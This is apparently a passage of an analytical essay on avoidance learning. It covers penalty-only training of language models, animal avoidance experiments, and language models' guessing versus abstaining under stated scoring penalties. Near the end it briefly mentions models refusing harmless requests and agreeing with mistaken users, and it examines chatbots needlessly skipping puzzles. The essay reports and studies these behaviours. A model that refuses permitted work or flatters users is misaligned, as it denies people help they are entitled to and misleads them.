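A model can become more accurate on average per attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts, because it solves some problems only rarely. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the model's success rate on other problems but lowers it on this one to 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to about 23 per cent.

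The differences on the competition problems are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% at Pass@256 is two problems. Rewards alone gave the highest Pass@1 on both competitions. The results support the claim that penalties alone can work well, but don't show that they are generally better than rewards.

Qwen3-4B has an optional "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode turned off. On MATH, penalties alone gave a Pass@1 of 94.0 and GRPO gave 93.9, close to the original model's 94.5 in thinking mode. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model. The model could already solve these problems in thinking mode, so the penalties may have removed answers that prevented it from using that ability.

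PPO and GRPO also differed from the other versions by including a term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. All versions received a small bonus for keeping their outputs varied, so penalties were not the only influence on training even in the penalty-only version.

### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token v a score z, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities π that add up to 1. When an incorrect answer contains token y, penalty-only training changes the logits in proportion to

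−π(y) × (1 − π(y)) for the token y

+π(y) × π(v) for every other token v

Suppose y has a probability of 0.5 and two other tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The changes to the logits are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. Applying them once changes the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. The more likely alternative gains about twice as much probability as the less likely one, although it was only 1.5 times as likely at the start.

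A single penalty therefore moves probability towards whatever the model's prior already favoured, even if that is also wrong. But the model will then sample the second wrong token more often and receive penalties for that too. Suppose only the third token is correct. The total effect of penalising both wrong tokens is

| | First token (wrong) | Second token (wrong) | Third token (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
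| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Change from penalising the first | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Change from penalising the second | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |

Rewarding only the third token would produce the same total, so the direction doesn't come from the prior alone. The test of correctness determines which tokens gain probability overall, while the prior determines how quickly they gain it and how the gain is divided among them. If the correct token had begun with a probability of one in a million, it would have gained almost nothing.

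Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, show exactly how wrong answers can identify right ones. If a model answers correctly with probability r, its answers are a mixture:

all answers = r × correct answers + (1 − r) × incorrect answers

Someone who knows the overall distribution of answers, the success rate and the distribution of incorrect answers can find the correct ones by subtraction. In the three-token example, the success rate r is 0.2. Among the incorrect samples, the first token appears 62.5 per cent of the time and the second 37.5 per cent. Multiplying these by the failure rate, 0.8, gives 0.5 and 0.3. These equal the two tokens' overall probabilities, so only the third token is correct.

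Chen and colleagues prove that a model could learn the distribution of correct answers from incorrect ones alone, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Even then, it couldn't recover a correct answer that the original model never gives. Their practical method, which also trains on correct answers, beat training on correct answers alone and matched or exceeded GRPO in experiments with Qwen models of two sizes. The results support the value of learning from mistakes, but the experiments don't replicate penalty-only training.

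Zhu and colleagues obtained different models from rewards and penalties, which could happen even if the two have the same average effect. Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses each half the time. Penalty-only training changes nothing, because neither method gives a wrong answer. Rewarding a correct answer makes the method the model happened to use more likely next time and the other less likely. These changes cancel on average, but a particular model can drift towards one method and eventually stop using the other.

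The training records fit this explanation. Models trained only with rewards quickly lost variety in their answers, while those trained only with penalties remained about as varied as the base model. The models learned from several groups of samples before generating new ones, so averages calculated for fresh samples do not strictly apply.

Penalties also leave much of the prior intact. If a wrong answer contains a token with a probability of 0.99, such as a word required by grammar, the penalty changes its logit in proportion to only −0.0099, compared with −0.25 for the token with a probability of 0.5 in the earlier example.

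Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined when penalty-only training continued for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards at a tenth of their usual size prevented the decline. The decline may happen because some problems remain too hard for the model, so penalties keep lowering the probability of its wrong answers when it has no correct answer to gain that probability.

### Whether the models could have stalled

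Zhu and colleagues don't discuss blank or unfinished answers, but they gave every answer +1 if it was correct and −1 if it wasn't, so these presumably counted as incorrect. Answers also had a maximum length, so a model could not have escaped a penalty by reasoning forever. In effect, the models had no safe way to do nothing, so we can't tell from the results whether penalties alone would keep a model working when it could decline without a penalty.

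The same calculation suggests that penalising only wrong answers might favour whichever other response was already more likely. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a correct answer with probability 0.3 and "I don't know" with probability 0.2. The logit changes are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, as before, so the correct answer gains more than declining does. If we swap the probabilities of those two responses, declining gains more, although the penalties are identical.

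If correct answers are also rewarded, the figures in the original case become −0.40 for the wrong answer, +0.36 for the correct one and +0.04 for declining. The reward distinguishes answering correctly from declining, which the penalty alone treats differently only because of the prior. With three possible outcomes, a reward and a penalty are no longer interchangeable, because adding a constant cannot turn a scheme that penalises only one outcome into one that rewards only one of the others.

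An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in how often they decline to answer at the start. If penalties alone made one copy more accurate and the other mostly silent, the difference would have to come from how often each copy declined to begin with.

### Learning what wrong answers look like

Wrong answers can be informative even when they aren't used as penalties. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a language model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on incorrect answers, so the second copy learned to make wrong answers more likely. To answer a new question, the combined system scored each option by taking the log-probability the first copy assigned it and subtracting the log-probability the second copy assigned it.

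On a test of school science questions, the original Mistral-7B model scored 60.0 per cent. Training on correct answers raised this to 66.3 per cent, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2 per cent. Much of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct examples typically added less than one.

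Hamdan and Yuret also replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model and got similar results. They suggest that a few hundred wrong answers could not have taught the model much science, so it must already have had the knowledge. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account of the prior.

Training on plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" for the question "Which substance is a compound?", helped most, but even irrelevant answers, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to about 70 per cent. The second copy may therefore have learned something about what the wrong options in a test look like, as well as which answers are false.

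These results are weaker evidence about avoidance than they might seem, because the second copy learned to imitate wrong answers and the avoidance came from a minus sign that the researchers added afterwards. Each question also offered only a few options, so ruling out the wrong ones was enough to find the right one. Hamdan and Yuret note that their system cannot easily write its own answers, a task in which ruling out a few possibilities would leave countless others.

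### Whether prohibitions are better than preferences

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses Zhu and colleagues' results to support a much broader claim, that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences for training language models. He presents no new experiments. He argues that what people prefer depends on the situation and involves many connected qualities, so no set of examples can fully specify it, whereas errors are separate and finite, and we can check each one on its own. He also argues that each new prohibition removes possible answers without restoring any, so with enough prohibitions almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

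One reason to take this seriously is that people can often recognise a fault even when they can't describe an ideal answer. Cheng also points to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. People choosing the better of two answers sometimes prefer the one that agrees with them, so the model may learn to agree. A rule against false statements would not encourage this.

However, mathematics problems do not have the structure that Cheng describes. A problem usually has one correct final answer and infinitely many incorrect ones, so the correct answer is easier to specify. The automatic check compares the model's answer with the known correct one and penalises every mismatch. It needs no list of errors, because its definition of an error already contains the positive target.

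Cheng also appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming examples can prove it. But the answer to a mathematics problem is not usually a universal claim about infinitely many cases, so a check can show that it is right as firmly as it can show that another answer is wrong.

The argument about shrinking possibilities is sound, but it doesn't show that the remaining answers will be good. Suppose a model could give 1,000 answers, of which 10 are good, and prohibitions remove 900 bad ones. Only 10 of the remaining 100 answers are good. Cheng relies on the model's existing competence to choose well among them, so good answers again depend on the prior as well as the prohibitions.

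A model can also obey many prohibitions by saying nothing. Cheng's examples include rules against generating malware, inventing citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts, none of which an empty answer would break. Zhu and colleagues' experiments presumably penalised empty answers, so their success doesn't show that rules like Cheng's would produce a useful model. We could add a rule against unhelpful answers, but then we would need to specify what counts as helpful.

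Cheng accepts part of this objection. He says that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to define through prohibitions, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. This position is more plausible than the claim that prohibitions work better in general. It resembles the training in which Zhu and colleagues combined penalties with rewards a tenth of their usual size.

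The other methods he cites do not all support the broader claim either. By his own description, one of them, KTO, learns from answers labelled desirable as well as those labelled undesirable. Another, NPO, is meant to make a model forget certain data, so its success does not show that prohibitions can produce behaviour that people want.

Cheng predicts that more capable models will write shorter answers with more information per token and will agree less often with false claims, because they have learned more about what not to say. But a model that answered every question with one short, irrelevant fact could do well on all three measures.

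## Avoidance learning in animals and people

The language models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments kept making mistakes, so they received penalties throughout training. An animal, by contrast, can become so good at avoiding electric shocks that it receives no more of them, and it often keeps up the avoidance even though it gets no food or other reward for it. *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward* (Gross, 2006) gives the example of a monkey that learns to press a button to avoid a bitter drink, and may keep pressing even if the drink never comes again. This is hard to explain with theories in which a behaviour lasts only while something reinforces it.

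Early behaviourists rejected the obvious explanation, that the monkey presses the button to prevent the drink, because it makes an event that hasn't happened the cause of the behaviour. *Safety out of control* points out a second, practical difficulty: unpleasant events are absent nearly all the time. A rat receives no shock after scratching itself, so the absence of a shock can't be enough to explain why it learns to press a lever.

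### Fear and relief

In the 1940s, the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed a solution known as two-factor theory. An animal first learns to fear a signal, such as a tone, because a shock follows it. It then learns whatever action gets it away from the signal, because this reduces the fear. The reinforcement is therefore an actual event, the drop in fear, which occurs when the animal acts. In the experiments of the time, the animal's response usually turned off the signal or took the animal away from it. According to *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015), Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product of escaping the signal.

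The robot arm of Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues learned to turn away from its joint limits in a similar way, because the result was better than its critic had predicted. If V is the predicted return from a state, the difference is

prediction error = reward + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Suppose V is −0.8 while the tone sounds and 0 on the safe side of the box. If a program jumps across and receives no reward, the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−0.8), or +0.8, which makes the jump more likely.

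Two-factor theory implies that the animal will stop jumping once it is no longer afraid. Richard Solomon, Lyman Wynne and their colleagues tested this in the early 1950s with dogs that had learned to avoid a severe shock by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The researchers then turned off the shock permanently and kept sounding the buzzer. The dogs kept jumping, some for at least 200 trials. About ten trials after mastering the task, they were also jumping before their bodily signs of fear began, so these signs came too late to explain the jumps.

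Solomon and Wynne tried to reconcile this with Mowrer's theory. If a dog jumps quickly, it leaves before its fear develops, so the fear has no chance to fade. When the dog is slow on one trial, the fear returns, and the relief after the jump strengthens the habit again. This would explain how a little fear could maintain a lot of jumping, but it means that most jumps happen without the fear that was supposed to motivate them.

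The dogs also had little opportunity to discover that the shock was off. A simple program would persist for the same reason. Suppose it has learned estimates of −1 for staying and −0.1 for jumping, which takes effort. It chooses at random on 5 per cent of trials and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate, so it stays on 2.5 per cent of trials, or one in 40. After we turn off the shock, each stay moves the estimate for staying halfway to 0, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and then about −0.06. The program therefore needs four stays before the estimate for staying exceeds the one for jumping, which takes 160 trials on average. If it never chose at random, its outdated estimate would keep it jumping for ever, without fear or a goal.

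The lack of evidence that the shocks had stopped probably explains only part of why the dogs kept jumping. Solomon's group blocked some jumps with a glass barrier, which forced the dogs to stay and find that no shock came. Most still jumped when they could. Either they had not learned enough from the blocked trials or the jump had become a habit that no longer depended on what they expected.

Evidence from therapy also suggests that relief matters less than Mowrer thought. Therapists treat phobias by exposing patients to what they fear. Two-factor theory implies that if patients leave while still afraid, the relief will reinforce their avoidance. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about as much whether their fear was high or low when the exposure ended.

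### Avoidance without a warning

In 1953, Murray Sidman showed that rats can learn to avoid shocks without a warning signal such as a light or tone. They shouldn't be able to do this if animals learn to avoid by escaping from a frightening signal. In his procedure, shocks arrive at regular intervals unless the rat presses a lever, and each press postpones the next shock. For example, shocks might come every 5 seconds until the rat presses, and the next shock might then come 20 seconds after the latest press. A rat that keeps pressing at least once every 20 seconds receives no more shocks.

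Defenders of two-factor theory replied that the passage of time could serve as the warning. A rat that last pressed 18 seconds ago might be more afraid than one that has just pressed, and pressing would relieve this fear. An experiment could rule this out only if the shocks came at unpredictable times.

Herrnstein and Hineline (1966), in *Negative reinforcement as shock-frequency reduction*, used shocks that came at random times, and pressing a lever only lowered their average rate. Suppose a rat has a 30 per cent chance of a shock every two seconds, or an average of nine shocks a minute, and a press reduces the chance to 10 per cent, or three a minute, until the next shock. The rat can press and receive a shock a moment later, or do nothing and go without one for a while. To benefit from pressing, it has to be sensitive to the difference in average rates.

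Herrnstein and Hineline obtained 15 learning curves from 16 rats. Some curves rose at once and others after a long delay. The rats pressed the lever more when pressing reduced the shock rate by more. When the researchers then made the shock rate independent of pressing, some rats pressed as many as 20,000 more times before they stopped. Those for which pressing had reduced the shock rate least persisted longest. We should expect this if the rats had to detect the change from experience, because the loss of a small benefit is hard to notice among random shocks.

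These results weaken the claim that avoidance always requires fear of a signal, but they don't rule it out. A rat might learn that the feeling of having just pressed the lever goes with fewer shocks, so that this feeling brings relief. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* shows that a signal the experimenter provides can have a similar effect. Rats learned to avoid shocks that came without warning, and each successful response produced a signal during the safe period that followed. When the researchers removed the signal but kept the safe period, the rats made fewer avoidance responses. The signal had therefore been reinforcing those responses, in addition to any effect of receiving fewer shocks.

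### Uneasiness and drives

Two-factor theory was meant to explain avoidance. Some thinkers have gone further and treated all motivation as an attempt to get rid of something unpleasant. This is an older form of the strong claim that avoiding negative feedback can explain behaviour without a positive goal.

John Locke came close to explaining behaviour by avoidance alone in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He first wrote that the will follows whatever seems to be the greatest good, but in the second edition, of 1694, he argued that the will usually responds to the most pressing "uneasiness" a person feels at the time. His example is a drunkard who knows that drinking is ruining his health and estate, and admits that these matter more, but goes back to the tavern because he is uneasy without his drink and companions. Locke thought that a perfectly content person would have no motive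 except to remain so.

However, Locke also described desire as uneasiness at the absence of some good. The drunkard's uneasiness makes him get up, but his desire for drink and company takes him to the tavern rather than to church. So in Locke's account discomfort can start an action, but the account doesn't show that discomfort alone can determine the action's direction.

The psychologist Clark Hull turned a similar idea into a theory of learning in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). A lack of food, water or safety produces a drive, an unpleasant state that makes an animal active. Whatever the animal does just before the drive falls becomes more likely in future. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food because eating reduces its hunger, just as a rat being shocked learns to press a lever that turns off the shock. In this theory, all reinforcement is negative reinforcement in the psychologist's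 sense, because it always reduces an unpleasant state.

Hull's theory predicts that nothing will reinforce behaviour unless it reduces a drive. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby gave hungry rats a solution of saccharin, which is sweet but contains no usable energy. The rats learned to run to it and to choose the arm of a maze that contained it, although drinking it left their need for food unchanged. In 1951, Sheffield and other colleagues reported that male rats would also run to a female even when the experimenters always separated them before ejaculation, which should have left the sexual drive at least as strong as before.

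In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to stimulate themselves. Some rats pressed hundreds of times an hour when the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area near the middle of the brain. As far as anyone could tell, they weren't hungry, thirsty or in pain. They stopped pressing soon after the experimenters turned off the current, unlike the dogs that kept jumping long after their shocks had ended. This may be because a rat that presses a dead lever finds out immediately that it no longer works, while a dog that jumps in time notices no change.

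Drive theorists had several replies. Neal Miller and others distinguished a drive from the bodily need behind it, so a sweet taste might dull hunger for a while even if it supplied no energy. Rats might also have learned as pups, from their mothers' milk, that sweetness comes with food, but that association should weaken if a rat repeatedly tastes sweetness and gets no food. The current in Olds and Milner's experiment might have reduced a drive directly, or it might have both created a drive and satisfied it. If it did both, that would explain why the rats stopped responding soon after the current stopped.

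These replies are weak because they can explain almost any result. In 1953, Robert Butler found that monkeys in a closed box would learn to choose the correct colour when the only reward was a 30-second look at the laboratory through a window. Drive theorists could say that looking reduced a drive to explore. But if the only evidence for that drive is that looking reinforced the behaviour, the theory no longer predicts what will be reinforcing. In the dark-room argument, the claim that an animal leaves because it "expected to explore" has the same weakness.

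A drive explains more when we can measure it separately. We can deprive a rat of food for longer and check whether it eats more, works harder and learns faster. This works fairly well for hunger, which may sometimes motivate animals in the way Hull described, but the evidence against him makes it doubtful that relief is all they work for. Hull's theory later included something closer to attraction. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes his proposal that training also produces an expectation of reward, which then motivates the response.

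### Avoiding harm as a reward

We can also try the opposite reduction and treat successful avoidance as a kind of reward. If it is one, it should affect the brain in some of the same ways as an ordinary reward.

In *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006) scanned the brains of 16 people as they chose between pairs of abstract pictures. In some pairs, choosing the better picture won a dollar 60 per cent of the time, and choosing the worse one won a dollar 30 per cent of the time. In other pairs, the choice avoided the loss of a dollar, with the same odds. The researchers looked at the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that other studies had found to respond to money, pleasant smells and attractive faces.

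| What was at stake | Outcome | Screen | Activity in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning $1 | Won | Picture of a dollar | Rose |
| Winning $1 | Did not win | Blank | Fell |
| Losing $1 | Did not lose | Blank | Rose |
| Losing $1 | Lost | Crossed-out dollar | Fell |

The middle two rows are the most informative. In both cases, people saw the same blank screen and neither gained nor lost money, but the activity moved in opposite directions depending on whether they could have gained or lost money.

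This fits the view that avoiding a loss is rewarding, but it doesn't show that the activity caused anyone to learn. Another brain region, the caudate nucleus, responded more to winning than to avoiding a loss, and the ventral striatum, which is deeper in the brain, tracked prediction errors for wins but not for avoided losses. After the experiment, people found both pictures from the losing pairs less pleasant than before, including the one they had learned to choose, which more often protected them from a loss.

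Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their result may not explain why animals keep avoiding when they no longer receive shocks. Their participants still lost money occasionally, so they always had a reason to keep avoiding.

### Comparing outcomes with their context

*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way for a neutral outcome to become rewarding. In the experiment, 28 people chose between pairs of symbols. In a winning pair, one symbol won half a euro 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In a losing pair, one symbol lost half a euro 25 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. People learned about equally well with both kinds of pair.

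Ordinary Q-learning has trouble reproducing this. The symbols in the winning pair are worth 37.5 and 12.5 cents on average, and those in the losing pair −12.5 and −37.5, so the better symbol is ahead by 25 cents in each pair. But the learner tries the worse symbol less and less, so its estimate for that symbol may stay near its starting value of 0. If the estimate gets only halfway to the true value, the estimated gap is 37.5 − 6.25 = 31.25 cents in the winning pair, but only −12.5 − (−18.75) = 6.25 cents in the losing pair. The learner collects too little evidence about the symbol it avoids, so it learns to avoid more weakly than it learns to win.

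Palminteri and colleagues' alternative model also learns the average value of each pair and subtracts it from the outcomes. The average is 25 cents for the winning pair and −25 cents for the losing pair. Once the model has learned these averages, winning and avoiding a loss both count as +25, and not winning and losing both count as −25, so the two problems become the same. This model fitted people's choices better than ordinary Q-learning did.

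It also predicted a mistake that people made after the training, when they compared symbols from different pairs. For half of the pairs, they had seen during training what the symbol they rejected would have given them, which makes a pair's average easier to learn. Among the symbols from these pairs, they chose the better losing symbol more often than the worse winning symbol, although the losing symbol had lost them 12.5 cents on average and the winning symbol had won them 12.5. Relative to the average of its pair, the losing symbol is worth +12.5 cents and the winning symbol −12.5.

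The adjustment was only partial. If people had used only relative values, they would have liked the better symbols from each pair equally, but they preferred the winning one. No money depended on these comparisons, so people may also have been less careful than usual.

*The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence* found that adolescents, unlike adults, learned to seek rewards better than to avoid punishments. Ordinary Q-learning shows the same difference. So comparing outcomes with their context may be a skill that people develop rather than something every learner must do.

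Kim and colleagues found that only part of the brain's reward system responded to avoided losses, possibly because their participants saw only the result of their own choice. In Palminteri and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, when people saw only that result, the ventral striatum responded to wins and the anterior insula to losses. When they also saw the result of the other choice, the ventral striatum responded to avoided losses too, and the insula stopped responding to losses.

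A larger study, *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, scanned 82 people as they learned to avoid one of two threats. Successful avoidance activated several frontal regions more than unsuccessful avoidance did. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was also more active when people avoided a threat than when they learned that something was safe. Early in learning, though, regions that respond to threats were more active. This would make sense if people have to learn that a situation is dangerous before escaping from it can be rewarding.

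Animal experiments provide causal evidence that brain scans alone can't. *Safety out of control* notes that drugs that block dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, interfere with avoidance learning. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes how pain relief releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rodents. Reward and punishment can share a learning mechanism without being processed identically throughout the brain. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* finds that punishments amplify the brain's response to rewards in the same situation, and cites evidence that people learn about the two separately before combining them in a choice.

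Relief can reinforce an escape without making an animal look for danger so that it can escape again. We would expect animals to do that if avoiding harm were a reward just like food. When the tone starts, the predicted return falls from 0 to −0.8, a prediction error of −0.8. When the animal escapes, the error is +0.8. Without discounting, the two errors cancel, so the animal gains nothing by going back for another tone. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which activity fell at the start of a trial with a possible loss and rose when no loss came.

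### What artificial learners lack

The persistence of Solomon's dogs and the rewarding effect of relief both have simple counterparts in artificial learners, because each depends only on how predictions change with experience. The same is true of judging an outcome against its context, which group-relative training already does.

Hull's drives are different because they recur. A rat that has eaten will be hungry again tomorrow, so it would have to keep finding food even if relief were its only motive. Locke's contented person would not stay content for long either. The paused game player had no such recurring need, and a network doesn't acquire one just because its training included penalties. An animal driven only by discomfort could therefore lead a busy life, but this is weak evidence that a trained network could.

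Knowing what an animal preferred before an experiment also helps us interpret its inaction. Krypotos and colleagues describe a procedure in which a rat starts in a brightly lit compartment beside a dark one. Rats prefer the dark, so an untrained rat soon goes in. If it receives a shock there, it tends to stay in the light next time. We can attribute its inaction to the shock because we know it would otherwise have entered the dark compartment. Similarly, when a language model declines to answer, we need to know how often it declined before the penalties.

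A prediction of harm may lead to avoidance more directly in animals than in programs. An animal that needed several encounters with a predator to learn to run away would probably not survive them, and the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that animals instead rely on defensive reactions typical of their species. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, people saw pictures of two objects, one of which was always followed by a shock. The researchers then removed the electrodes and asked people to make symbolic movements towards or away from the pictures. People were faster to avoid the object that had preceded shocks and to approach the other one, although the movements had never prevented a shock. In a program with separate predictions and actions, predicting a penalty affects what the program does only if the designer or the training connects predictions to actions.

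Even in people, the connection between detecting harm and being motivated to avoid it can fail. *Pain, decisions, and actions* describes patients with pain asymbolia, who react weakly to pain and lack the motivation to avoid it. They often have severe injuries, partly because pain doesn't lead them to protect themselves. So evidence that a system detects harm or predicts a penalty isn't enough to show that it has an aversion.

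## Language models that seem to avoid disapproval

If a language model was penalised for wrong answers during training, we might explain its "I don't know" as an attempt to avoid being wrong. Models also refuse harmless requests, agree with users who are mistaken, and write despairing messages after repeated criticism. All these behaviours can look like fear of disapproval.

### Why models guess

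Under the usual rules for testing language models, a model never scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that most tests reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, and declining to answer is worth nothing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Rewards used in training can have the same effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate. They had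 the model state its confidence and added a reward for how closely that confidence matched the outcome.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is 0 when p = t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. At 60 per cent confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

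*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of the rule with no negative scores, from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t. These are the earlier scores multiplied by 1 − t, with t then added, so the best policy is the same. A model that declines seems to be avoiding a penalty under the first version and collecting a reward under the second.

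### Whether stated penalties change what models do

Unlike a penalty in training, a penalty described in a prompt doesn't change the model. A model might follow the scoring rule as an instruction without any aversion to being wrong. It might also have an aversion to being wrong that doesn't depend on the stated number. But if it declines to answer in order to avoid the stated penalty, it should decline more often when the penalty is larger.

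Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99 per cent sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models answered almost every question, however large the penalty. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

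The models would have scored higher by following their own stated confidence. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-nano put its confidence at 51 per cent on average, although even a penalty of 10 justifies answering only at about 91 per cent or above. Its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.69. If it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough, it would have scored −0.004, just below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

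*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found something similar with 1,273 medical questions, where none of the eleven models declined to answer under any of the five penalty conditions. But on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 4.9 per cent of the time at baseline and 20.8 per cent with a penalty of 100. A model averse to being wrong should decline questions it will probably get wrong. The models tested on Humanity's Last Exam almost never declined, which counts against the avoidance explanation for them.

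Some models respond more strongly, but how they respond depends on the prompt's wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that one prompt worked for GPT-4o, but that with the same prompt Gemma 3 27B declined less than 5 per cent of questions until the stated threshold reached 80 per cent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent. According to Moon, this work also showed that confidence causes one model to answer or decline. This is evidence that an internal estimate guides behaviour, but not that the model is averse to being wrong.

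Moon tested how much the prompt's wording matters, using 12 small open models (three training stages from each of four families). Some prompts included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average percentage of 500 factual questions that the models declined to answer.

| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
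| Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

Adding the line had a large effect, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the models decline slightly less often in both rows. With the line, the models already declined so often at 0.5 that the rate had little room to rise, but this doesn't explain why it didn't rise in the first row. Moon also tried other prompts. At a threshold of 0.75, with an added line that only asked for brevity, the models declined 9 per cent of questions. When the prompt gave permission to decline but no threshold, they declined 55 per cent.

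The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be wrong. To check this, Moon gave them their own answers along with a stated probability that each was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models did better on this test, but their decisions about ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

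Moon then trained one model, OLMo 3, to answer or decline appropriately at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, which it had not seen in training, the model answered only 1 per cent of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93 per cent. A request for brevity doesn't make a wrong answer less wrong, so a habit tied to the wording of the prompt can explain the change more easily than an aversion to being wrong can.

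Larger models may follow such rules better. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. They still answered too often, and at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by declining every question. Moon also reports that *I-CALM* (2026) varied the payoffs described in the prompt and found that a reward for declining to answer affected models' decisions far more than a penalty for errors did.

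### Skipping puzzles with lifelines

In an informal experiment described online, one writer gave several chatbots 20 extremely hard maths puzzles and asked them to maximise their score, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chatbots attempted every puzzle. When the writer offered ten "lifelines", each of which let a chatbot skip a puzzle for 0 points, most used two or three. Using them was a mistake, because a guess can't score less than a skip and might score more. The writer interpreted the results as avoidance.

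The writer argued that training had punished wrong answers, so hard questions created a "tension" that the chatbots reduced by skipping them. In this account, a competing pressure to be helpful kept the chatbots from skipping too many.

The writer reported more than 40 runs but gave no counts for each chatbot, so we can't tell how consistent the effect was. For comparison, the writer tested only one base model, a version of Llama trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It used no lifelines, and the writer took this as evidence that assistant training caused the skipping. But the base model may have just been worse at following the rules of the game. One chatbot with a contrarian persona also used no lifelines, although the writer didn't know how its training differed.

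Moon's results suggest a simpler explanation, that models often decline because the prompt mentions that they can. Mentioning the option raised the rate of declining from 4 to 54 per cent, even with no scoring rule. The word "lifeline" may have added to this effect, since quiz-show contestants usually use lifelines on hard questions.

The writer asked why a company would train its models to skip questions. Companies have a good reason to train models to admit ignorance, and that habit could carry over to a game where skipping loses points. The loss is also tiny here. If a chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of solving each puzzle, skipping three lowers its score by 0.06 points on average.

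The number of lifelines used also changed with the number on offer. The writer thought this ruled out a fixed confidence threshold, but the number on offer might also indicate how many puzzles the questioner expects the chatbot to skip. The tension theory has the same weakness as Hull's theory of drives, which is that it fits almost any result. It can explain few skipped puzzles by strong pressure to be helpful, and many by strong tension.

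A better experiment would keep the scoring the same and change the wording, for example by telling the chatbot that it may leave puzzles blank. If the skipping stopped, the word "lifeline" would explain it better than tension over wrong answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

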